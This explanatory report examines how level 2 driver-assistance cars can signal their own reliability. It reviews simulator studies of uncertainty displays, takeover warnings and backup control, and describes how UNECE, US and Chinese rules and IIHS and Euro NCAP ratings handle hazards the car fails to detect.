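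Drivers seem to want to know how reliable the system is. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which every driver asked to know how certain the automation was that it could handle the current situation. Drivers also frequently overestimate how well level 2 systems perform in adverse conditions, according to *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review.

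### What the level can be based on

A car can estimate its own reliability from several sources, which differ in how much notice they give.

| Source | What lowers the level | How early the car can know |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Fog, glare, spray, darkness | As conditions get worse |
| Lane markings | Worn, missing or conflicting lines | A few seconds ahead, when the lines come into view |
| Recognition confidence | Shapes the software can't identify clearly | Once the object is in view |
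| Map | Junctions, merges, exit ramps, sharp bends | Minutes ahead, if the map is correct |

The designer then has to combine these into one reliability level. Suppose a car scores its visibility at 0.9, the lane markings at 0.95, its recognition confidence at 0.9 and the road layout at 0.2, because a difficult junction is ahead. The average is 0.74, which looks reassuring. The lowest score, 0.2, is a better guide, because one weak point is enough to cause a failure.

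A single reliability level also does not show which part of the driving it refers to. The San Antonio driver was on a straight, lit highway that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, so a display based on lane markings and map data would probably have shown a high level. That level would have been accurate for steering but not for braking, because the Ford's cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle at that speed.

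### The first uncertainty displays

Hopkins reviews several early experiments. In one from 2013, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a cartoon face with a puzzled look three seconds before adaptive cruise control met a situation it might not handle. Drivers had to intervene in only some of these situations. The face increased the shortest time to collision by 1.1 seconds on average, and drivers who saw it trusted the system more.

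In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested a display of seven stacked boxes that emptied as visibility outside the car fell. A marker at the second box showed the level below which the automation's performance was no longer guaranteed. Drivers who had the display took over faster when they had to, and trusted the automation less. But they got more done on an unrelated task, which suggests they watched the road less.

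In 2015, Stockert and colleagues found the opposite effect on side tasks. Drivers who saw a bar that turned from green to yellow to red did less of the side task and braked an average of four seconds sooner when the cruise control failed. Hopkins points out that Beller and Stockert automated only the car's speed, while Helldin automated the steering too. If that explains the difference, Helldin's less encouraging result is the one that applies to level 2.

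An indicator can also draw drivers' attention away from the road. In a 2017 experiment by Dogan and colleagues, drivers knew that their traffic-jam system worked only below 50 km/h. As the traffic thinned and the car sped up, they watched the speedometer rather than the traffic, and they took over no better than drivers whose system switched off without such a clue. Kraft and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers on real roads preferred a display with six status indicators to a simpler one, but they spent more time looking at it and less time looking at the road.

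### The Toronto experiment

Hopkins compared a reliability display with an ordinary takeover request in a driving simulator at the University of Toronto. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. She taught them the limits of both, tested them, and let them experience two failures in a practice drive. They then followed another car along a rural road at 50 mph with their hands off the wheel, while they could earn 20 cents for each correct answer in a word-matching game on a tablet.

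Each person made four drives of about six minutes, two with a display and two without. In one drive of each pair, the car failed in a predictable way, by following the edge of the road into a right-turn lane at a junction instead of going straight. In the other, it veered off a straight road for no visible reason.

Nineteen drivers got the takeover request six seconds before the failure, as a beep and a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The other 17 had Helldin's seven-box display at the edge of their view of the road. Its level began to fall well before the failure and reached five boxes with 26 seconds to go. It dropped below the marker with six seconds to go, when the boxes turned orange and the same beep sounded.

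| Share of drivers who acted before the failure began | Request group, no display | Request group, with request | Reliability group, no display | Reliability group, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, junction | 21% | 95% | 47% | 100% |
| Hands on the wheel, straight road | 6% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Took over, junction | 5% | 37% | 18% | 94% |
| Took over, straight road | 0% | 41% | 0% | 82% |

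Without a display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.9 seconds sooner at the junction than on the straight road, so they were using what they had learned about the system's limits. But hardly any took over until the car went wrong, much like the Virginia drivers who waited to see what the car would do.

Both displays led drivers to take over earlier, the boxes by about two seconds more than the request. Hopkins suggests that drivers with the boxes had longer to decide. The timing only partly supports this. On average, these drivers put their hands on the wheel within about a second of the beep and took over about three seconds after it, so few can have acted on the falling boxes alone. The instructions also differed. Hopkins told the reliability group that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, but told the request group only to take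 over when the request appeared.

When the car veered off the straight road, the boxes and the request each reduced the time it spent out of its lane by 1.6 seconds.

Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because every fall in the boxes led to a failure, so the boxes mainly gave drivers more time. At 50 mph, a 26-second warning comes about 580 metres before the failure. A map could show a junction that far ahead. But no real car could predict that it would veer off a straight road half a minute later, so on the straight road Hopkins measured how people respond to a perfect forecast.

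That may explain why her drivers trusted the automation more with the boxes, while Helldin's trusted it less with nearly the same design. In Toronto, the boxes were never wrong. The simulator also couldn't make the car ignore a stationary object, so every failure was in the steering, where drivers can see the car go off course.

### Three dashboards in Massachusetts

Ebadi and Roberts (2019), in *Designing An Informative Interface for Transfer of Control*, tested a different kind of early warning. Their dashboard showed why the system might need help, such as a junction ahead, rather than how reliable it was. They randomly assigned each of 42 drivers to one of three dashboards. Each driver completed seven simulator scenarios, six with level 2 automation and one manually.

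| Dashboard | What it showed | Control taken back in time | Average takeover before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A blue light when the automation was on | 19% | 1.5 s |
| Basic | A status icon, plus a spoken and visual instruction to take control 5 seconds before a hazard | 63% | 4.1 s |
| Advanced | The same, plus an icon and a beep 8 seconds before a curve, merge, junction or detected object | 81% | 6.4 s |

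The percentages cover four scenarios: a merge, a curve where a parked truck hid a pedestrian, a junction where buildings hid a pedestrian, and an empty junction with a green light. They correspond to whole numbers of drives if each group had 12 people, but not if each had 14, so they may leave out six of the 42 drivers. The takeover times come from Ebadi's dissertation on the same experiment and cover only the first three scenarios.

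A gain of 2.3 seconds over the basic dashboard could matter a great deal. Ebadi cites a 2016 study by Samuel and colleagues in which distracted drivers anticipated 33% of pedestrian hazards when they took control four seconds beforehand, and 60% when they took control six seconds beforehand. But the advanced dashboard also gave its first signal three seconds earlier than the basic one, which could account for the whole gain. To find out whether giving a reason helped, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that received the plain instruction eight seconds ahead. Drivers with the advanced dashboard rated their situation awareness higher than those with the blue light did, but not significantly higher than those with the basic dashboard.

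The two hidden pedestrians are the part of the experiment most relevant to undetected hazards. No camera on the car could have seen them, so the instruction to take control came from the researchers' script. The junction icon is more realistic, because a car can use a map to show it without detecting anyone. At the empty junction, where no instruction followed, five drivers with the advanced dashboard took over with only the icon to prompt them, and nobody in the other groups did. Most drivers with the advanced dashboard still left the automation on, although it might have missed a pedestrian there.

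### When the software is confidently wrong

A reliability display can show only the uncertainty that the car can measure. Suppose a pale trailer stands across the road under a bright, overcast sky. The camera is clean, distant trees look sharp, and the lane markings are crisp up to the trailer. The map shows an ordinary stretch of highway. The recognition software has found two cars in the next lane, both with high confidence, but it has classed the side of the trailer as sky. Every input to the display is good, so all seven bars are full.

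The error doesn't lower the confidence figure because of how the software calculates it. Recognition software commonly gives each patch of the image a raw score for every category it knows and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the side of the trailer scores 6 for "sky" and 1 for "vehicle", and other categories score too low to matter, the share for sky is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 99.3%

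This figure shows how far one score exceeds the other, so it can be high but misleading if the scores are wrong. A display that averages the confidence of detected objects has the same problem, because the average leaves out the undetected trailer. The Philadelphia car's emergency-braking confidence stayed at zero with a stopped Elantra in its lane, as it might have on an empty road.

Engineers can look for detection mistakes by running several versions of the software and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps when the versions make different errors. But versions trained on similar images can all make the same error, such as classifying a trailer as sky, and this method then misses it because there is no disagreement.

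A reliability display can make this kind of error worse. Seven full bars are usually right, as is a lane shown as empty on a display of recognised objects, so the driver has a reason to look away even when the car has missed something.

### Whether poor conditions predict misses

Defenders of these displays can reply that a warning can be useful even if the car can't detect a particular miss. If the system misses more objects in fog than in clear weather, the car can warn the driver about the fog.

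Suppose a car meets 1,000 hazards in poor conditions and 9,000 in good ones. It misses one in 50 in poor conditions, or 20, and one in 1,000 in good conditions, or nine. Suppose a driver without a display catches 80% of the hazards the car misses, and that seeing low bars on a display raises this to 95%. The number of hazards that both car and driver miss then depends on what the driver does when the bars are full.

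| Conditions | Hazards the car misses | Uncaught, no display | Uncaught, driver just as alert with full bars | Uncaught, driver relaxes with full bars and catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Total | 29 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 7.3 |

With these figures, the display halves uncaught misses if the driver stays alert. It does harm if full bars cause the driver to catch fewer than about 47% of the misses in good conditions. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the drivers in Helldin's study did more of their other task when they had the boxes.

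The reply also holds only if misses are concentrated in certain conditions and the car can recognise those conditions. Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust fit the first requirement, although NHTSA chose them because visibility was poor. They count against the second, since the software often failed to detect that its cameras were degraded. Some misses are also unrelated to conditions. The recognition software in the Tokyo experiment missed every motorcycle in clear simulated weather, so a display based on visibility would have shown full reliability throughout.

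A carmaker could check the assumption with recordings from its own cars. People would mark every vehicle and pedestrian in the video, and engineers would count how many the software failed to detect at each level of the display. If the software missed a much larger share with two bars than with seven, the bars would be a useful warning about undetected hazards. If the rates were about the same, the bars might still be a fair guide to how well the car steers, but they wouldn't help drivers judge what it had failed to detect.

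A test with drivers would need a failure that happens while the bars are full. The Toronto and Massachusetts studies did not include one, because every driver with a working warning display received a signal before every failure that the researchers analysed. The results show that people respond well to a correct warning, but for undetected hazards it is more important to know how they respond when the display is wrong.

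### Objects the car sees but can't name

The sensors might register something solid in the lane, such as a fallen mattress, that fits none of the software's categories. If the car discards all such objects, it loses useful information. The display could instead show them with a general mark for "something is there".

To help design a dashboard symbol for objects on the road, Ebadi and Roberts asked ten drivers in Massachusetts what it should look like. Four drew a traffic cone, and eight wanted the words "object detected" beside the symbol.

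*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes guiding the driver's eyes to the unclassified object. A camera in the cabin would detect where the driver was looking. Software would then plot a path from that point to the object, through other places that mattered for the takeover, such as a car in the next lane. A head-up display would show marks along this path, each appearing when the driver's gaze reached the one before, and tones would signal urgency.

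The stops along the way are meant to keep drivers from fixing on the hazard and steering towards it. But if each stop takes 0.4 seconds, two of them delay the driver's first look at the object by 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres. Marking the object first and the escape route second might be better in an emergency.

Shleibik and colleagues have not yet built or tested their concept. They also assume that an anomaly detector has already found the object, which is the hardest step. Such a detector could detect the mattress, because its shape stands out from the road. It would detect the pale trailer only if the trailer registered as an anomaly, and the trailer is dangerous because it looks like ordinary sky.

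A general mark would bring false alarms as well, since shadows, steam, plastic bags and patches of new tarmac can all look unusual.

### What it costs to signal doubt often

Reliability displays have the same difficulty, because most stretches of poor visibility pass without incident. Suppose an owner uses the system for 300 hours a year and the display shows low reliability for 10% of that time. If the car misses one dangerous object a year in those conditions, the owner has to watch with extra care for 30 hours to catch it. Setting the display to show low reliability only in worse conditions might reduce this to six hours, but the miss would then be more likely to happen while the display still shows high reliability.

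The puzzled-face display Beller tested is encouraging because it helped drivers even though, many of the times it appeared, nothing happened afterward. But they saw it during an experiment, not every foggy morning for a year. In *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 96 studies of how cars alert drivers and noted that people sometimes find driver-assistance warnings so annoying that they drive worse or ignore the warnings completely.

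A less intrusive signal annoys people less but is easier to overlook. In an early phase of the Massachusetts project, ten people drove with the small blue light that showed when the automation was on. Seven looked at the dashboard just after the prompt to switch the automation on, but only four said afterwards that they had seen the light. Drivers could also miss a slowly falling stack of bars. In Toronto, nobody had to notice the bars unaided, because a beep sounded at the threshold.

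Mehrotra and colleagues compiled existing guidelines, one of which is to give drivers continuous feedback as long as it doesn't distract them. Their examples of such feedback are showing whether the system is on, off, available or malfunctioning. A car can report these states with little risk of being wrong, because they describe its own equipment. A graded level of reliability, however, is a prediction about the road ahead, and drivers can judge how much to trust it only if the carmaker has checked it against what the system missed.

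## What regulators and rating bodies require

In the European Union and many other places, a carmaker must convince an approval authority that a level 2 car meets United Nations rules before selling it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and no federal performance standard covers level 2 systems.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main set of rules for level 2. Countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists 61 parties that apply this one. Amendments since 2024 have relaxed the requirement to hold the wheel but kept the basic approach.

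UNECE accepts that level 2 systems will fail to recognise some conditions, and expects the driver to be in control at all times. Like Koopman, it is concerned that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. But most of its requirements apply to things the car has detected, so they do little when the system misses a hazard.

| Duty under the 2024 text | Does it help when the car has missed a hazard? |
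|---|---|
| Show whether the system is active and which manoeuvres it plans | No, because continuing straight ahead is not a manoeuvre |
| Warn of faults and limits that the car has detected | Only if the cause of the miss, such as a blocked sensor, is one the car can detect |
| Justify to the authority any limits that the car cannot detect | Possibly, by exposing consistent blind spots before the car goes on sale |
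| Warn an inattentive driver | Yes, if the driver looks up in time |
| Stop the car if the driver does not respond | Rarely, because the car will usually reach the hazard first |
| Include automatic emergency braking | Yes, if it detects what the level 2 system missed |
| Tell owners about the system's limits | Yes, for known blind spots, if owners read and remember them |

### What the car must show

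Carmakers do not have to show which vehicles and pedestrians the software has recognised, so they can leave out the kind of marks tested in Tokyo.

The duty to announce planned manoeuvres doesn't cover a car about to hit a stopped van in its lane, although it seems closer to the planned path tested in Guangzhou. UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change of course that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, and this car is staying in its lane. A more general clause requires messages that help the driver understand the system's intended actions. A carmaker could comply by drawing the path, but the clause doesn't specify how to convey those actions.

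The requirement to justify undetectable limits comes closest to addressing missed hazards. UNECE defines a "system boundary" as a measurable limit or condition within which the system is designed to work. If the car can't detect that it has reached a boundary, the carmaker must document this and satisfy the authority that the system is still safe. This requirement might apply to software that never recognises motorcycles, like the software in Tokyo. The Ford's failure to detect the Elantra in Philadelphia would probably not count as a boundary, because the system was supposed to recognise cars.

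Ford's 65 mph rule would be easier to regulate, because the car measures its own speed. If a carmaker declared such a rule as a boundary, the car would have to alert the driver on reaching it. UNECE also requires a system that detects a risk of collision to "aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe. UNECE uses "aim to" for duties that a system can't always fulfil, but designing a system to hold its speed towards a stopped car that the sensors have registered is hard to reconcile with that duty.

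In addition to the manual, carmakers must give owners free information about the system's capabilities and limits in language that non-specialists can understand. They may not describe the system in a misleading way. UNECE admits that neither it nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this material.

### When the car must warn and when it must stop

The 2024 text sets how soon a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond to a driver who keeps looking away. Carmakers can make the car warn earlier or go directly to a stronger warning.

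| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a stop | 500 m |

A request to hold the wheel must come within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver does not respond, a stronger request must follow within another ten seconds.

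Ford's BlueCruise would have met the first two time limits for looking away, and the 0.2-second look at the road that reset its timer is also UNECE's minimum. But UNECE requires the look to be long enough for the situation, and carmakers must deal with repeated short glances like the San Antonio driver's. It sets no limit on the number of glances, so the carmaker and the authority have to decide how many are too many.

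A driver who watches the road but expects the car to brake, as drivers did in Volvo's experiments, would go undetected under the clauses on attention. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring checks for physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

If the driver never responds, the car must come to a safe stop. On a highway, a car that can change lanes after the driver confirms must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during such a stop, where this is possible and safe. This would reduce the danger of stopping in a live lane, where two Tesla drivers died in 2025. If the system starts more than one such stop, it must stay off for the rest of the trip.

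Level 3 cars have to give drivers more notice than level 2 cars. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that the UN rules for level 3 lane keeping require at least ten seconds for a handover. A level 2 car approaching a limit it has detected needs to give only "appropriate lead time".

### The United States, China and the safety ratings

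US regulators have published advice on level 2 design rather than binding requirements. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (2018), which Campbell, Brown and colleagues wrote for NHTSA, covers how to show which mode the automation is in, how to hand over control and how to help drivers form accurate mental models.

Campbell and colleagues also describe several ways of dividing work between people and machines. The oldest, which Bainbridge criticised, is to automate as much as possible and leave people the rest. They say this approach calls for automating only functions that will never suddenly need a person's help. Level 2 automation leaves the driver the remaining tasks, but it can suddenly need the driver's help.

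The driver-monitoring rule that the NTSB has requested would fill part of the gap in federal regulation of level 2 systems. Hua and colleagues note that the US has no federal regulation for level 3 and above either.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems, which it calls "combined driver assistance", with a proposed start date of January 2027. The draft includes checks on drivers' hands and gaze, so, like the UN rules, it relies partly on keeping the driver attentive.

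Safety ratings can put pressure on carmakers where the law does not. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, began grading level 2 systems in 2020. It scored how well the car drove, kept the driver engaged, and coped in an emergency, each out of 100. The total was the emergency score plus the lower of the other two, so good automation could not make up for poor driver engagement. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for driving and 95 for emergencies but only 36 for engagement, which gave it 131 points out of 200 and a "moderate" grade.

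Euro NCAP tests whether a car using cruise control responds to a stationary car, including one revealed when the car ahead changes lanes. A level 2 driver also needs to know how often the car misses stopped vehicles at night or in rain, which a pass on a test track doesn't show.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has concentrated on the driver. Its *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends increasingly urgent reminders, from a brief visual one to pulses of the brakes, and finally stopping the car. It says the driver should lose access to the system for the rest of the drive after one such stop or too many reminders. This is stricter than the UN rule, which requires a lockout only after more than one stop.

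In March 2024, the institute published its first ratings of these safeguards. One of the 14 systems was "acceptable", two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", including BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems. The ratings cover monitoring, reminders and the driver's involvement, and do not measure how often a system misses a hazard. A system with a good rating could therefore miss more hazards than a system with a poor rating.

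### Tesla's approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 under Regulation 171. Other EU countries can accept the system on their own roads, but EU-wide approval needs a vote by national representatives. At least 15 of the 27 member states (55%) must agree, and they must represent 65% of the EU's population. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting countries to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

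The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote could take place on 15 December 2026. Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. This name describes the driver's role better than "Full Self-Driving", which suggests that the driver has nothing to do.

*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports fast approval. Tesla argues that the system makes driving safer. RDW's approval is some evidence for this, because RDW examined material that the public has not seen.

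In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that a committee could meet in private and allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on one country's approval. These roads have more pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic than the motorways where hands-free systems have mostly operated, so there are more hazards that a system could miss.

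*Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the evidence for Tesla's FSD to be thinner than the company claims. In the US, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works after footage emerged of 43 Tesla drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The footage is a reason to test the monitoring, but it can't show how common sleeping is or whether the cars eventually responded.

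In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the system can exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This change would give drivers more time to catch a hazard the system misses. In a 50 km/h zone, the system's highest speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which shortens the stopping distance under hard braking from about 27 metres to 15.

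To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know how often the system misses hazards on European roads and how often drivers catch what it misses. RDW's confidential safety review might contain these figures.

### Keeping the driver steering

IIHS recommends changing the driver's task as well as monitoring the driver more closely. Under its principle of shared control, the driver can adjust the steering at any time without switching off lane centring. The wheel gives little resistance near the middle of the lane and more when the car drifts towards the road's edge or an occupied lane. The car never changes lanes or overtakes without the driver's input. IIHS argues that drivers lose track of traffic when they can change lanes just by flicking a lever.

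UNECE allows a system to stay active while the driver steers, and it limits the force needed to override the system's steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

The Leeds drivers responded sooner when steering than when supervising, which suggests that shared steering would help. A driver who keeps making small corrections might retain some of this advantage. Volvo found that holding the wheel made no clear difference, but this does not rule out a benefit from shared steering, because the car was steering while those drivers held the wheel.

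Shared steering leaves the braking problem largely unsolved. The cruise control sets the speed, so a driver who is steering may still expect the car to slow down for a stopped van. Asking drivers to approve manoeuvres doesn't help either, since there is no manoeuvre to approve when the car stays in its lane. To test shared control properly, researchers would need to repeat something like Volvo's experiment with a car that leaves part of the steering to the driver.

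### Letting the car back up the driver

Designers could also reverse the roles, so that the driver drives and the automation steps in only when the driver is distracted. A van that the automation fails to detect would then be dangerous mainly if the driver overlooks it too.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compared the two arrangements at Delft University of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to seven groups and analysed the results of 89. Two groups supervised a level 2 system in a simple desktop simulator, one with a hand on the wheel and the other with hands off. Four groups drove with some form of backup, and one drove without automation. During the drive, everyone also did a memory task with numbers on a laptop beside the simulator.

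In the backup groups, an eye tracker checked whether drivers had looked away for three seconds. In two of these groups, if they had, the automation took over, steered to the centre of the lane and gradually slowed down. In the other two, it did this only if the system also predicted that the car would leave the road or hit something. Each drive lasted less than three minutes and included a fallen tree and, about a minute later, a stalled motorcycle. The researchers programmed the automation to drive through both, as if it had not detected them.

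| | Supervising | Driving with backup | Driving without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time visually distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| Hazards to which the driver did not respond | 16 of 52 (31%) | 3 of 102 (3%) | Not reported |
| Collisions with a hazard | Not reported | 45 of 102 (44%) | 0 of 24 |

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that backup reduced distraction and failures to respond. The difference in distraction is convincing for this task, but the 31% and 3% are not directly comparable because the researchers measured responses differently in the two groups. They checked the recorded data for steering or braking by supervising drivers, but relied on an experimenter's notes about whether drivers with backup seemed to notice the hazard and try to avoid it.

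The collisions are a more serious problem for the backup design. In 19 of the 45, the driver tried to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation. The researchers attribute another 18 to malfunctions that left the wrong party in control. In five, they could not tell whether the driver was aware of the hazard. Only three involved a driver who made no attempt to avoid it.

Cabrall and colleagues treat the first two groups of collisions as artefacts. That is reasonable for the malfunctions, but any backup system must return control quickly. Because of a programming error, drivers had to look at the road for four seconds, rather than two, before they counted as attentive. The motorcycle appeared only about two seconds before impact, so a driver who looked up at that moment could easily be too late. A production car could avoid much of this problem by letting the driver's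 steering override the automation immediately, as UNECE requires of level 2 systems.

The backup was less intrusive when it waited for a predicted conflict than when it took over whenever the driver looked away. The automation drove 17% of the time instead of 56%, and drivers covered more distance. Drivers who could see when the backup was active also rated the waiting version higher (6.3 out of 10, compared with 3.9). The paper reports no loss of safety, based on time off the road and drivers' own ratings. But the groups with the waiting version had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, compared with 12 in 52 for the other version. Because of the malfunctions, it is hard to know how much of that difference would remain in a working system.

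Two of the backup groups were not told that the backup existed, on the theory that drivers can't rely on help they don't expect. Drivers in these groups were distracted about as much as drivers who could see the backup's status (55% and 53% of the time), so hiding it showed no benefit. Three minutes may be too short for overreliance to develop. In a real car, though, owners would probably learn about the feature from advertising or from feeling it take over. If regulators classed the backup as a level 2 system, hiding it would also conflict with UNECE's requirement to show when such a system is active.

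Even if a backup system worked well, buyers would lose much of what they want from level 2. They would have to drive all the time, and the automation would help only when they had stopped paying attention.

### The case for hands-free supervision

Makers of hands-free systems can argue that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention, and that a camera measures more directly where the driver is looking. The fka project's results support this argument, since its hands-free drivers with gaze monitoring did not take systematically longer to intervene. Carmakers can also limit hands-free driving to suitable roads. IIHS said in 2020 that Cadillac's Super Cruise worked only on highways that its engineers believed it could handle.

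The Delft experiment seems to contradict this case. When the fallen tree appeared, ten of the 13 supervising drivers with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with two of the 13 who had a hand on it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 experiments. Two drivers in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle, probably because the others had learned from the tree to expect trouble.

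However, both groups looked away about three-quarters of the time, and no camera warned them to look up. The two findings are compatible if holding the wheel helps a distracted driver but adds little when a camera already keeps the driver's eyes on the road. IIHS recommends monitoring drivers in several ways, including with a camera and through their steering corrections, because each method can fail. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera probably classified looking at a phone as looking at the road.

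Regulators have moved towards the carmakers' position. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes amendments that would let cars skip requests to hold the wheel, and the United Nations (2025) announced that the amendments had become binding on 26 September 2025. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to the amended text, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), that its rules rest on data from a limited number of vehicles and will need continual review.

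GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal that would allow cars to withhold these requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 181 metres in the five seconds that the 2024 text allows before a request to look at the road.

In June 2026, governments adopted another series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Norway's representative had welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but, GlobalAutoRegs reports, was concerned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring level 2 too close to automated driving. A driver who neither steers nor decides when to change lanes does little except watch for the car's mistakes.
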